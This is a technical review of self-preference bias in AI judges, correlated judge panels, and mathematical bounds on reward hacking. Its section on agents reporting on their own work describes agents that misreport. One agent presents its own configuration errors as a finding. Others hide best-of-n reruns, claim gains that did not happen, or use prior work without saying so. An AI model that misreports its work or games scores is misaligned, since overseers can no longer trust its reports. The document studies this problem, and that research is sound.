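| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 |
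| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 12.4% | 7.6% | 4.8 |

QwQ-32B picked its own answers 93 percent of the time, and the gold judges picked them nearly as often. Llama overrated its own answers even though it picked them in only 12.4 percent of the same comparisons.

The smaller scores in the table may be noise. If a judge and the gold vote disagree on a quarter of 500 prompts, the DBG score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The gold vote is also only a moderately good substitute for human judgment. On 100 prompts, human annotators gave the larger of two Llama models a win rate of 63 percent and the gold vote gave it 66 percent. But the two agreed on only 74 of the individual comparisons, and with those win rates they would agree on about 54 by chance.

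The same bias also produces a lower score when one model is much better than the other. A bias of 1 adds 23 points to the win rate if the two answers are equally good, but only 3 points if $\delta$ is 3. QwQ-32B's low score therefore doesn't prove that it is less biased than the judges in closer contests.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead compared each judge's Elo rating of its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. Elo ratings, also used in chess, turn wins and losses into a single number. On the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o rated itself 38 percent lower than the others did, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90 percent higher. On the researchers' own prompts, the differences ranged from −21 to +56 percent.

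The signs of the percentages are more informative than their sizes, which depend on an arbitrary starting point because Elo ratings, like reward-model scores, have no natural zero. The other judges can also be wrong, in which case an accurate judge would look biased. But the results suggest that self-preference is not universal, and that a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's rating of itself.

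### Familiarity, recognition and labels

One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity, because a model can easily predict its own wording and judges may favor predictable text. Chen and colleagues tested the role of wording by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same attractive style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version from 3.3 to 1.4. They found that rewriting barely changed the content, so part of the bias probably came from style. Rewriting may also have narrowed the difference in quality between the answers, which would lower the smaller model's score even if its bias stayed the same.

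Judges may also favor their own work because they recognize it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models better at recognizing their own text also prefer it more strongly. This is a correlation, and familiarity with the text could produce both the recognition and the preference.

Chen and colleagues found that training two different kinds of model on the same dataset reduced self-preference in both, perhaps because their answers became more alike. If that is the reason, a judge may also favor the answers of any model that learned from the same data. A judge with a different name, or even from a different developer, would then not necessarily be independent.

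Chae and colleagues removed wording as a factor. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for writing a story. Each model did this 30 times. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7 percent of the time. All ten then graded the 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one.

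Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The largest difference was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly all selections one of two adjacent scores. The remaining advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

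In a second experiment, the researchers told the judges who had made each selection. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 by other models that it had scored almost the same without labels. They presented every selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The average scores for the two groups were 4.92 and 4.91 with the "own" label, and 4.50 and 4.48 with the "other" label. Scores were therefore about 0.4 points higher with the "own" label, and the true author made almost no difference.

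All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores on average and the "other" label lowered them. A judge that believes it wrote something, even if it did not, will therefore tend to overrate it, so recognizing its own writing could cause self-preference in ordinary text. The blind result does not rule this out, because the selections contained none of the judges' own wording. Developers can easily hide the author's name from a judge, but this does not help when an agent reviews its work in the same session, because the session already shows that the agent wrote it.

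### Do stronger judges overrate themselves less?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, larger models usually had lower DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had a score of 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion had a score of 2.1. When the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 judged their own and each other's answers, the smaller model had a score of 21.6 points and the larger had a score of 0.4.

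Some of this difference probably comes from how competent the judges are. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers half the wins. If a gold judge gives those answers 8 percent of the wins, the random judge's DBG score is 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own work. Chae and colleagues cite a more general estimate by Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute almost 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

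Stronger judges are also less prone to other biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0 percent of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, but only 11.7 to 14.7 percent of those from four MiniMax models. The rate of bias toward answers padded with irrelevant text was 54.7 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13 percent for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, higher accuracy was associated with fewer reversed verdicts (correlation −0.957), though all the data came from one test.

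Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had two strong models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, score 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. For these pairs, they measured how often a judge picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not include its answers. To exclude judges that guess, they also required each judge to pick the better answer at least 80 percent of the time when the difference in quality was large.

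Among these models, greater capability was often unrelated to low self-preference, and sometimes went with more self-preference. Disagreement between the two scoring models weakens the method. Their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for calling two answers equal, so some "equal" pairs may have contained a better answer. A strong judge would be right to choose its own answer if it was the better one. On cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult, human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8 percent of the time.

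The two sets of results are compatible. More capable judges are less erratic, which lowers any measure that counts random verdicts as bias. It is much less clear that greater capability removes a judge's preference for its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average by asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict.

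### Panels with correlated errors

Developers often try to cancel out the faults of individual judges by taking a majority vote. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. But the judges may find the same questions hard. Yang, Hou and Yang model this by giving each question its own probability $q$ that a judge will get it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean $p$, the accuracy of a single judge, and their spread depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judges' errors. With an odd number $K$ of judges, the probability that the majority is right is

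$$P = \sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k} \frac{B(\alpha + k,\ \beta + K - k)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}, \qquad \alpha = ps, \quad \beta = (1-p)s, \quad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

where $B$ is the beta function. When $\rho$ is close to 0, every question is about equally hard. When it is close to 1, the judges are nearly always all right or all wrong.

Take three judges with $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.5$. Then $s = 1$, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$. For a question with a given $q$, the majority is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. Under this beta distribution, the average of $q^2$ is 0.595 and the average of $q^3$ is 0.5355, so

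$$P = 3(0.595) - 2(0.5355) = 0.714$$

Two extra judges raise accuracy by 1.4 percentage points instead of 8.4. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, all with judges who are right 70 percent of the time.

| Error correlation | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.6% |

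With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would reach only about 73 percent.

Real correlations can be higher than that. When Yang, Hou and Yang formed panels by sampling the same judge several times on LLMBar, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Estimates of panel accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 points on this test and 9.3 points on another. Including the correlation reduced the median errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. The researchers estimated $\rho$ from the same votes, so the small errors show that the formula describes these panels well, but not that it could predict the accuracy of a new one.

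Their main example is less persuasive. Panels of one, three and five samples from Qwen3-1.7B had accuracies of 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 percent. A single verdict from this judge is wrong more often than right, so even independent votes should not help. Five of them would lower the accuracy to about 43 percent.

Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. A panel can cancel opposite biases, such as GPT-4o rating itself low and GLM-4-Flash rating itself high, but not a bias that most members share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which trains a small network to pull every judge's ratings toward the consensus. The method raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but if most judges are biased toward long answers, the consensus will be too.

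### Agents that report on their own work

An agent that completes a long task usually also writes the report on it. The research group Epoch AI has tested such agents on work its own staff do, which makes Epoch the principal. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-center research and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

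*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded AI models' work by the criteria it uses for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent of the criteria met, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

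Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A second Epoch study shows how an agent can overstate its success even when the figures come from real tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the agents' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

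On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. It also made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work those methods built on.

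Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which inflates a score in the same way as best-of-n selection. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

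Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. It searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO" but did not mention SDPO in its account of the work. The study covers one research problem and a few agents, so it cannot show how common such reports are. The researchers found the problems only by checking each result and, in some cases, reading the agents' working notes.

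## Conditions under which a score bounds the principal's loss

Checking every result, as Epoch's researchers did, is slow and expensive. A developer who knows enough about a score's errors can sometimes limit the principal's loss without checking every result. The guarantees differ mainly in what the developer has to know.

Let $\hat r$ be the score and $r$ the true reward, on the same scale, with averages $\hat J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ under a policy. *Inflation* is the reported gain over the reference policy minus the true gain:

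$$I(\pi) = \big[\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] - \big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

### A limit on the error of every output

Suppose the score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every possible output. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average score and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average true reward. Then

$$\begin{aligned} J(\pi^*) &\le \hat J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon \\ &\le \hat J(\hat\pi) + \varepsilon \\ &\le J(\hat\pi) + 2\varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

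so regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. The first and third steps use the error limit, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. No smaller multiple of $\varepsilon$ would do. If two answers are worth 5 and 4 and both score 4.5, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and a system that breaks the tie the wrong way has a regret of 1.

A constant offset makes the bound needlessly loose. If the score equals the true reward plus 100, $\varepsilon$ is 100 and the bound is 200, though the actual regret is zero. The developer can avoid this by subtracting the best constant for each prompt before measuring $\varepsilon$.

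The limit on inflation is tighter when optimization is light. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, multiplies $2\varepsilon$ by the total variation distance, the share of probability that the policy has moved from some outputs to others. For best-of-two, this share is at most 25 percent, so inflation is at most $0.5\varepsilon$. For best-of-100, it is at most 94.5 percent, so inflation is at most $1.89\varepsilon$.

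No sample can establish $\varepsilon$, because it has to hold for outputs that nobody has seen, including the strange ones that optimization tends to find. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject the assumption of such a bound for realistic tasks because a score can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some situations.

### An error measured on the reference policy

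A developer can more easily measure the error on outputs from the reference policy, by having the principal rate a sample of them. To carry that measurement over to an optimized policy, the developer also needs to know how far the policy has moved. The *chi-squared divergence* measures this with the ratio $w(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which shows how many times more likely an output has become:

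$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w(y) - 1)^2\big]$$

Let $e = \hat r - r$ be the error, with mean $\bar e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ under the reference policy. Inflation is the change in the average error between the two policies. Since $w - 1$ averages zero under the reference policy, subtracting $\bar e$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

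$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)(e - \bar e)\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(w-1)^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(e-\bar e)^2\big]} = \sigma_e \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's outputs by score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest. Best-of-n makes an output at rank $u$ more likely by a factor of $n u^{n-1}$. The average of the square of this factor is $n^2/(2n-1)$, and subtracting 1 gives

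$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

At $n = 100$ the divergence is 49.3, so inflation is at most 7.0 times the standard deviation of the error. In the earlier best-of-100 example, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, the actual inflation was 1.77.

Mroueh proves an inequality that gives a tighter limit when the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Inflation is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. The earlier ceiling on true gain comes from the same inequality, which is applied here to the error. The table compares both limits with the actual inflation in the normal example.

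| Draws | Chi-squared divergence | Chi-squared limit | KL limit | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 2.06 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 49.3 | 7.02 | 2.69 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 22.3 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

The chi-squared limit grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}$, while the actual inflation grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. But the chi-squared limit has to hold for every error with the same standard deviation, and for some errors it is nearly exact. Suppose a reward model scores 99 percent of outputs correctly and overrates the other 1 percent by 10 points, enough to put them above all the rest. The standard deviation of the error is again about 1. A sample of 100 contains at least one overrated output 63 percent of the time, so best-of-100 has an inflation of 6.2, close to the chi-squared limit of 7.0. The KL limit is looser here, at 8.8,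 because an error like this is sub-Gaussian only with a $\sigma$ of about 3.3.

In this example, a developer could also misestimate $\sigma_e$. A sample of 50 rated outputs has a 61 percent chance of containing none of the overrated ones, in which case the developer would estimate the error at zero. Heavy-tailed errors make the estimate even less reliable.

The formulas for best-of-n give upper limits on the divergence. They are exact if scores vary continuously, but the true divergence is smaller if many outputs share a score or the policy has few outputs. For example, with three equally likely answers, chi-squared cannot exceed 2 however many draws the developer takes. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the usual KL formula can overstate the divergence by an arbitrarily large amount. The bounds still hold in these cases but are looser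 than necessary.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues require less information than the size of the error. They argue that designers choose a reward by imagining typical behavior and picking a quantity that correlates with success under that behavior. They call a score a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars share a road with human drivers, and the true goal is short commutes. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. However, an automated car learned to stop on the on-ramp indefinitely, which let highway traffic move freely and raised the average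 speed, while the cars behind it never got through.

Let $\hat G$ be a policy's gain in score over the base policy and $G$ its gain in true reward, each divided by its own standard deviation under the base policy. Their theorem is

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step above to the standardized score minus $\rho$ times the standardized true reward, a difference whose variance is $1 - \rho^2$. To use the theorem, a developer needs to know $\rho$ and the divergence but not the scale of the true reward. Despite the factor $1/\rho$, the largest guarantee the theorem can give rises with $\rho$. The right-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}\,(1 - \sqrt{1-\rho^2})/\rho$, which is $0.27\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at a correlation of 0.5 and $0.63\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at 0.9.

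In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst true reward that has the stated correlation with the score.

 The true reward splits into $\rho$ times the standardized score and an unrelated part of size $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. In the worst case, the unrelated part falls wherever the policy has become more active and rises wherever it has become less so. This gives

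$$G \ge \rho\,\hat G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \hat G^2}$$

For every policy, some true reward with the right correlation reaches this value exactly, so improving the guarantee requires more information. The correlation in the normal example is 0.71. The table compares the two guarantees with the actual gain.

| Draws | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Actual true gain |
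|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 100 | −3.47 | −2.86 | 1.77 |

Both guarantees reach zero at the same point, where $\hat G^2 = (1-\rho^2)\chi^2$. The robust version therefore guarantees a larger gain under light optimization, but it does not extend the guarantee any further from the base policy. Here neither version guarantees a gain beyond 12 draws, even though the true gain keeps growing.

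For tasks with many steps, the divergence has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

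They also prefer chi-squared to the usual KL penalty because it more heavily penalizes outputs that were once rare. For an output that has become 1,000 times as likely, the value averaged is 6.9 in KL divergence and 999 in chi-squared.

To test this, the researchers trained policies on five tasks with different penalties. In the chat task, a 70-million-parameter reward model supplied the score and an 8-billion-parameter one stood in for the principal. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty strength.

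| Task | Base policy | Score alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
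| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the score alone made every policy worse than its base policy, even though the score was correlated with true reward in all five tasks. Adding the chi-squared penalty improved the policy in all five. Its advantage over a KL penalty was small in the chat task, where GPT-4o-mini preferred the new policy's answers to the base policy's 52.8 percent of the time with chi-squared and 51.5 percent with KL. But the KL runs were less stable, and the win rate fell to 11.9 percent in one of the five KL runs. The researchers did not train a chat policy on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

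Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the penalty by its true reward is impossible in practice, since the true reward is unknown during training. They chose the correlation that gave the best worst-case return, from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing, and acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing it. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true returns. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because the policies were trained for them. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the robust policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

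Both methods fail in situations the base policy never visits, because a correlation measured on its behavior does not limit the true reward elsewhere. Both estimate the ratio of new to old behavior with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies. Liu and colleagues found that the original method had trained this network too little. When they trained it longer, the new policy spent much less time in situations the base policy had never visited.

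### When a low training loss bounds true error

A developer can sometimes infer the correlation from a training loss. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the base policy is some fraction of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 minus that fraction. For example, if the error is a tenth of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

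This resembles an older result about *surrogate losses*, which developers minimize because the loss they care about is too hard to minimize directly. For example, a classifier's error rate changes in jumps as its parameters change, so developers train it on a smooth loss. A surrogate is *calibrated* if minimizing it for each input leads to the choice with the fewest expected errors. For calibrated surrogates, the statisticians Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe derived a curve that converts any excess over the lowest possible surrogate loss into an upper bound on the excess error rate.

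The pairwise loss of a reward model is calibrated, and its limit has a short proof. Let $q$ be the probability that the principal prefers the first of two answers and $p$ the reward model's prediction. The excess loss on this pair is the KL divergence between the two probabilities, which by Pinsker's inequality is at least $2(p-q)^2$. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of one half, so $|p-q| \ge |q - \tfrac12|$. The wrong ranking adds $|2q-1|$ to the error rate. Combining these facts and averaging over pairs gives

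$$\text{excess error rate} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

Suppose the principal prefers the first answer 75 percent of the time and the model predicts 49 percent. The model's loss is 0.70 and the lowest possible is 0.56, so the excess error rate is at most 53 percentage points. The model picks the second answer, so it is wrong 75 percent of the time instead of 25, an excess of 50 points. To guarantee an excess of at most 5 points, a developer would need to bring the model's loss within 0.00125 of the lowest possible, which is hard to verify without knowing how much the principal's own judgments vary.

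The result bounds true error because the labels are the principal's and the new comparisons come from the same distribution as those on which the developer measured the loss. If another language model supplies the labels, a low loss bounds only the disagreement with that model. Optimization changes which outputs appear, so the new comparisons no longer come from the same distribution. Cauchy–Schwarz again gives a limit: a fault that affects a share $p_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference policy's outputs affects at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,p_{\text{ref}}}$ of the new policy's. For a fault in 1 percent of outputs and best-of-100, the limit is 71 percent. With the reward model that overrated one output in a hundred, the share reached 63 percent.

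### Distances between reward functions

The guarantees so far depend on one reference policy, while a distance between reward functions covers a wider range of behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why a developer might want this. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. In a test where A is available, the system chooses A and appears to share the user's preferences. If A is unavailable after deployment, the system chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

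A useful distance has to ignore differences that never affect a decision, such as the scale of the rewards and *potential shaping*. Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$. Along a path these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which no policy can change.

The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, called *EPIC*, removes shaping by replacing each reward with

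$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the developer chooses. It then removes scale by taking the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

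For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, $\gamma$ is zero and the adjustment only subtracts each prompt's average score. The two earlier reward models, which differed only by a constant for each prompt, both become 1, −1, 1, −1, so the distance between them is zero. In the example with true rewards of 2, 5 and 4, the scores 1, 3 and 6 have a correlation of 0.56 with the true rewards and a distance of 0.47. Multiplying the scores by ten or subtracting two from them leaves the distance unchanged. A score equal to the true reward plus 100 has a distance of zero. EPIC therefore distinguishes the harmful score from the harmless one, whereas the gap between score and true reward could not.

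EPIC also limits regret. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then under $R_A$ the regret from following $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

Here $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards, and $K$ is a number large enough that neither policy ever makes a transition more than $K$ times as often as it appears in the developer's chosen set. The bound holds even in environments the developer has not tested, as long as $K is large enough for them too. But it is very loose. With 10 states, two actions and a uniform set of transitions, a developer who knows nothing else has to use $K = 200$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 320, although no two policies' returns can differ by more than 20.

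A more basic objection, from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) in *STARC*, is that the EPIC bound is relative to the size of the reward function, while a principal cares about the reward lost as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies. That range can be tiny even when the reward function is large. For example, two reward functions might agree on enormous rewards for transitions that cannot occur and disagree about transitions that can. Their EPIC distance would be small, yet optimizing one could give the worst result under the other. Skalse and colleagues also prove that two reward functions can rank all policies identically and still have a positive EPIC distance. A small EPIC distance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for low regret as a fraction of that range.

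Their own family of distances, STARC, takes account of how the environment works. It ignores shaping and scale, and also any change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering its average. A certain reward of 1 counts as the same as a coin toss for 2 or nothing. After removing these differences, it rescales both reward functions to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. If a policy $\pi_2$ scores at least as high as $\pi_1$ under the learned reward, then under the true reward

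$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big) \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. A second constant gives a matching lower bound, because for any two reward functions some pair of policies has a regret proportional to $d$. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both an upper and a lower bound can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

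With one decision and $N$ possible outputs, the proof of the upper bound is brief. Center both rewards on zero and scale them to length 1, and call the results $u$ for the true reward and $\hat u$ for the learned one. Let $v$ be the change in the probabilities when the developer replaces $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$. The learned reward does not fall, so $\hat u \cdot v \ge 0$, and the loss of true reward is

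$$-u \cdot v \le (\hat u - u) \cdot v \le \|\hat u - u\|\,\|v\|$$

Converting this to a share of the full range gives a $U$ of $\sqrt{N/2}$. With a million possible outputs, a developer would need a distance below 0.00014 to limit the loss to 10 percent of the range. A language model has far more possible outputs than that, so the theorem is more useful for ranking reward models than for certifying one.

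Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and two versions of STARC had correlations of 0.856 and 0.873. In a simulated robot arm, they had to use samples to estimate the distance, and the results were less accurate. A reward that differed from the original only by shaping should have had a distance of zero, but the estimate was 0.90. This was still lower than the estimates for a random reward (1.38) and a reversed one (1.71).

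EPIC and STARC both compare the learned reward function with the true one, or something close to it, which is seldom available outside benchmarks. Without it, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and putting more trust in those that agree, though models could also agree because they share an error.

### Coverage and pessimism

A developer who has measured a score's error on the reference policy can use it to choose a better policy, not just to discount the final score. Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's quality by its root-mean-square error on the reference policy, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. They define a policy's *coverage* as the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over that policy's own outputs:

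$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gives one time in ten has a $C^{\pi}$ of 10. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy's average score is within $b(\pi) = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C^{\pi}}$ of its average true reward, so a lower $C^{\pi}$ gives a tighter bound.

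A *pessimistic* developer subtracts this possible error from the score and chooses the policy with the highest value of $\hat J(\pi) - b(\pi)$. Call it $\hat\pi$. For any other policy $\pi^*$,

$$\begin{aligned} J(\hat\pi) &\ge \hat J(\hat\pi) - b(\hat\pi) \\ &\ge \hat J(\pi^*) - b(\pi^*) \\ &\ge J(\pi^*) - 2\,b(\pi^*) \end{aligned}$$

The regret is at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. This has the same form as the $2\varepsilon$ bound, but the developer does not need to limit the error of every output. It is enough that some good policy stays close to the reference policy. Overrated outputs far from the reference policy do not weaken the bound.

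Suppose $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is 0.1. The reference policy gives a good answer that scores 0.8 10 percent of the time, and a worthless one that scores 1.0 0.01 percent of the time. The worthless answer is so rare that it barely affects $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, but a policy that maximizes the score will choose it. The pessimistic developer subtracts 0.32 from the good answer's score and 10 from the worthless one's, and so chooses the good answer.

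Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan earlier made a similar argument for rewards learned from comparisons, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The usual estimate of the weights converges to the right values with enough data, but a policy that maximizes the estimated reward can still do badly when the comparisons cover some features poorly. A pessimistic policy does well if the comparisons cover the features of a good policy.

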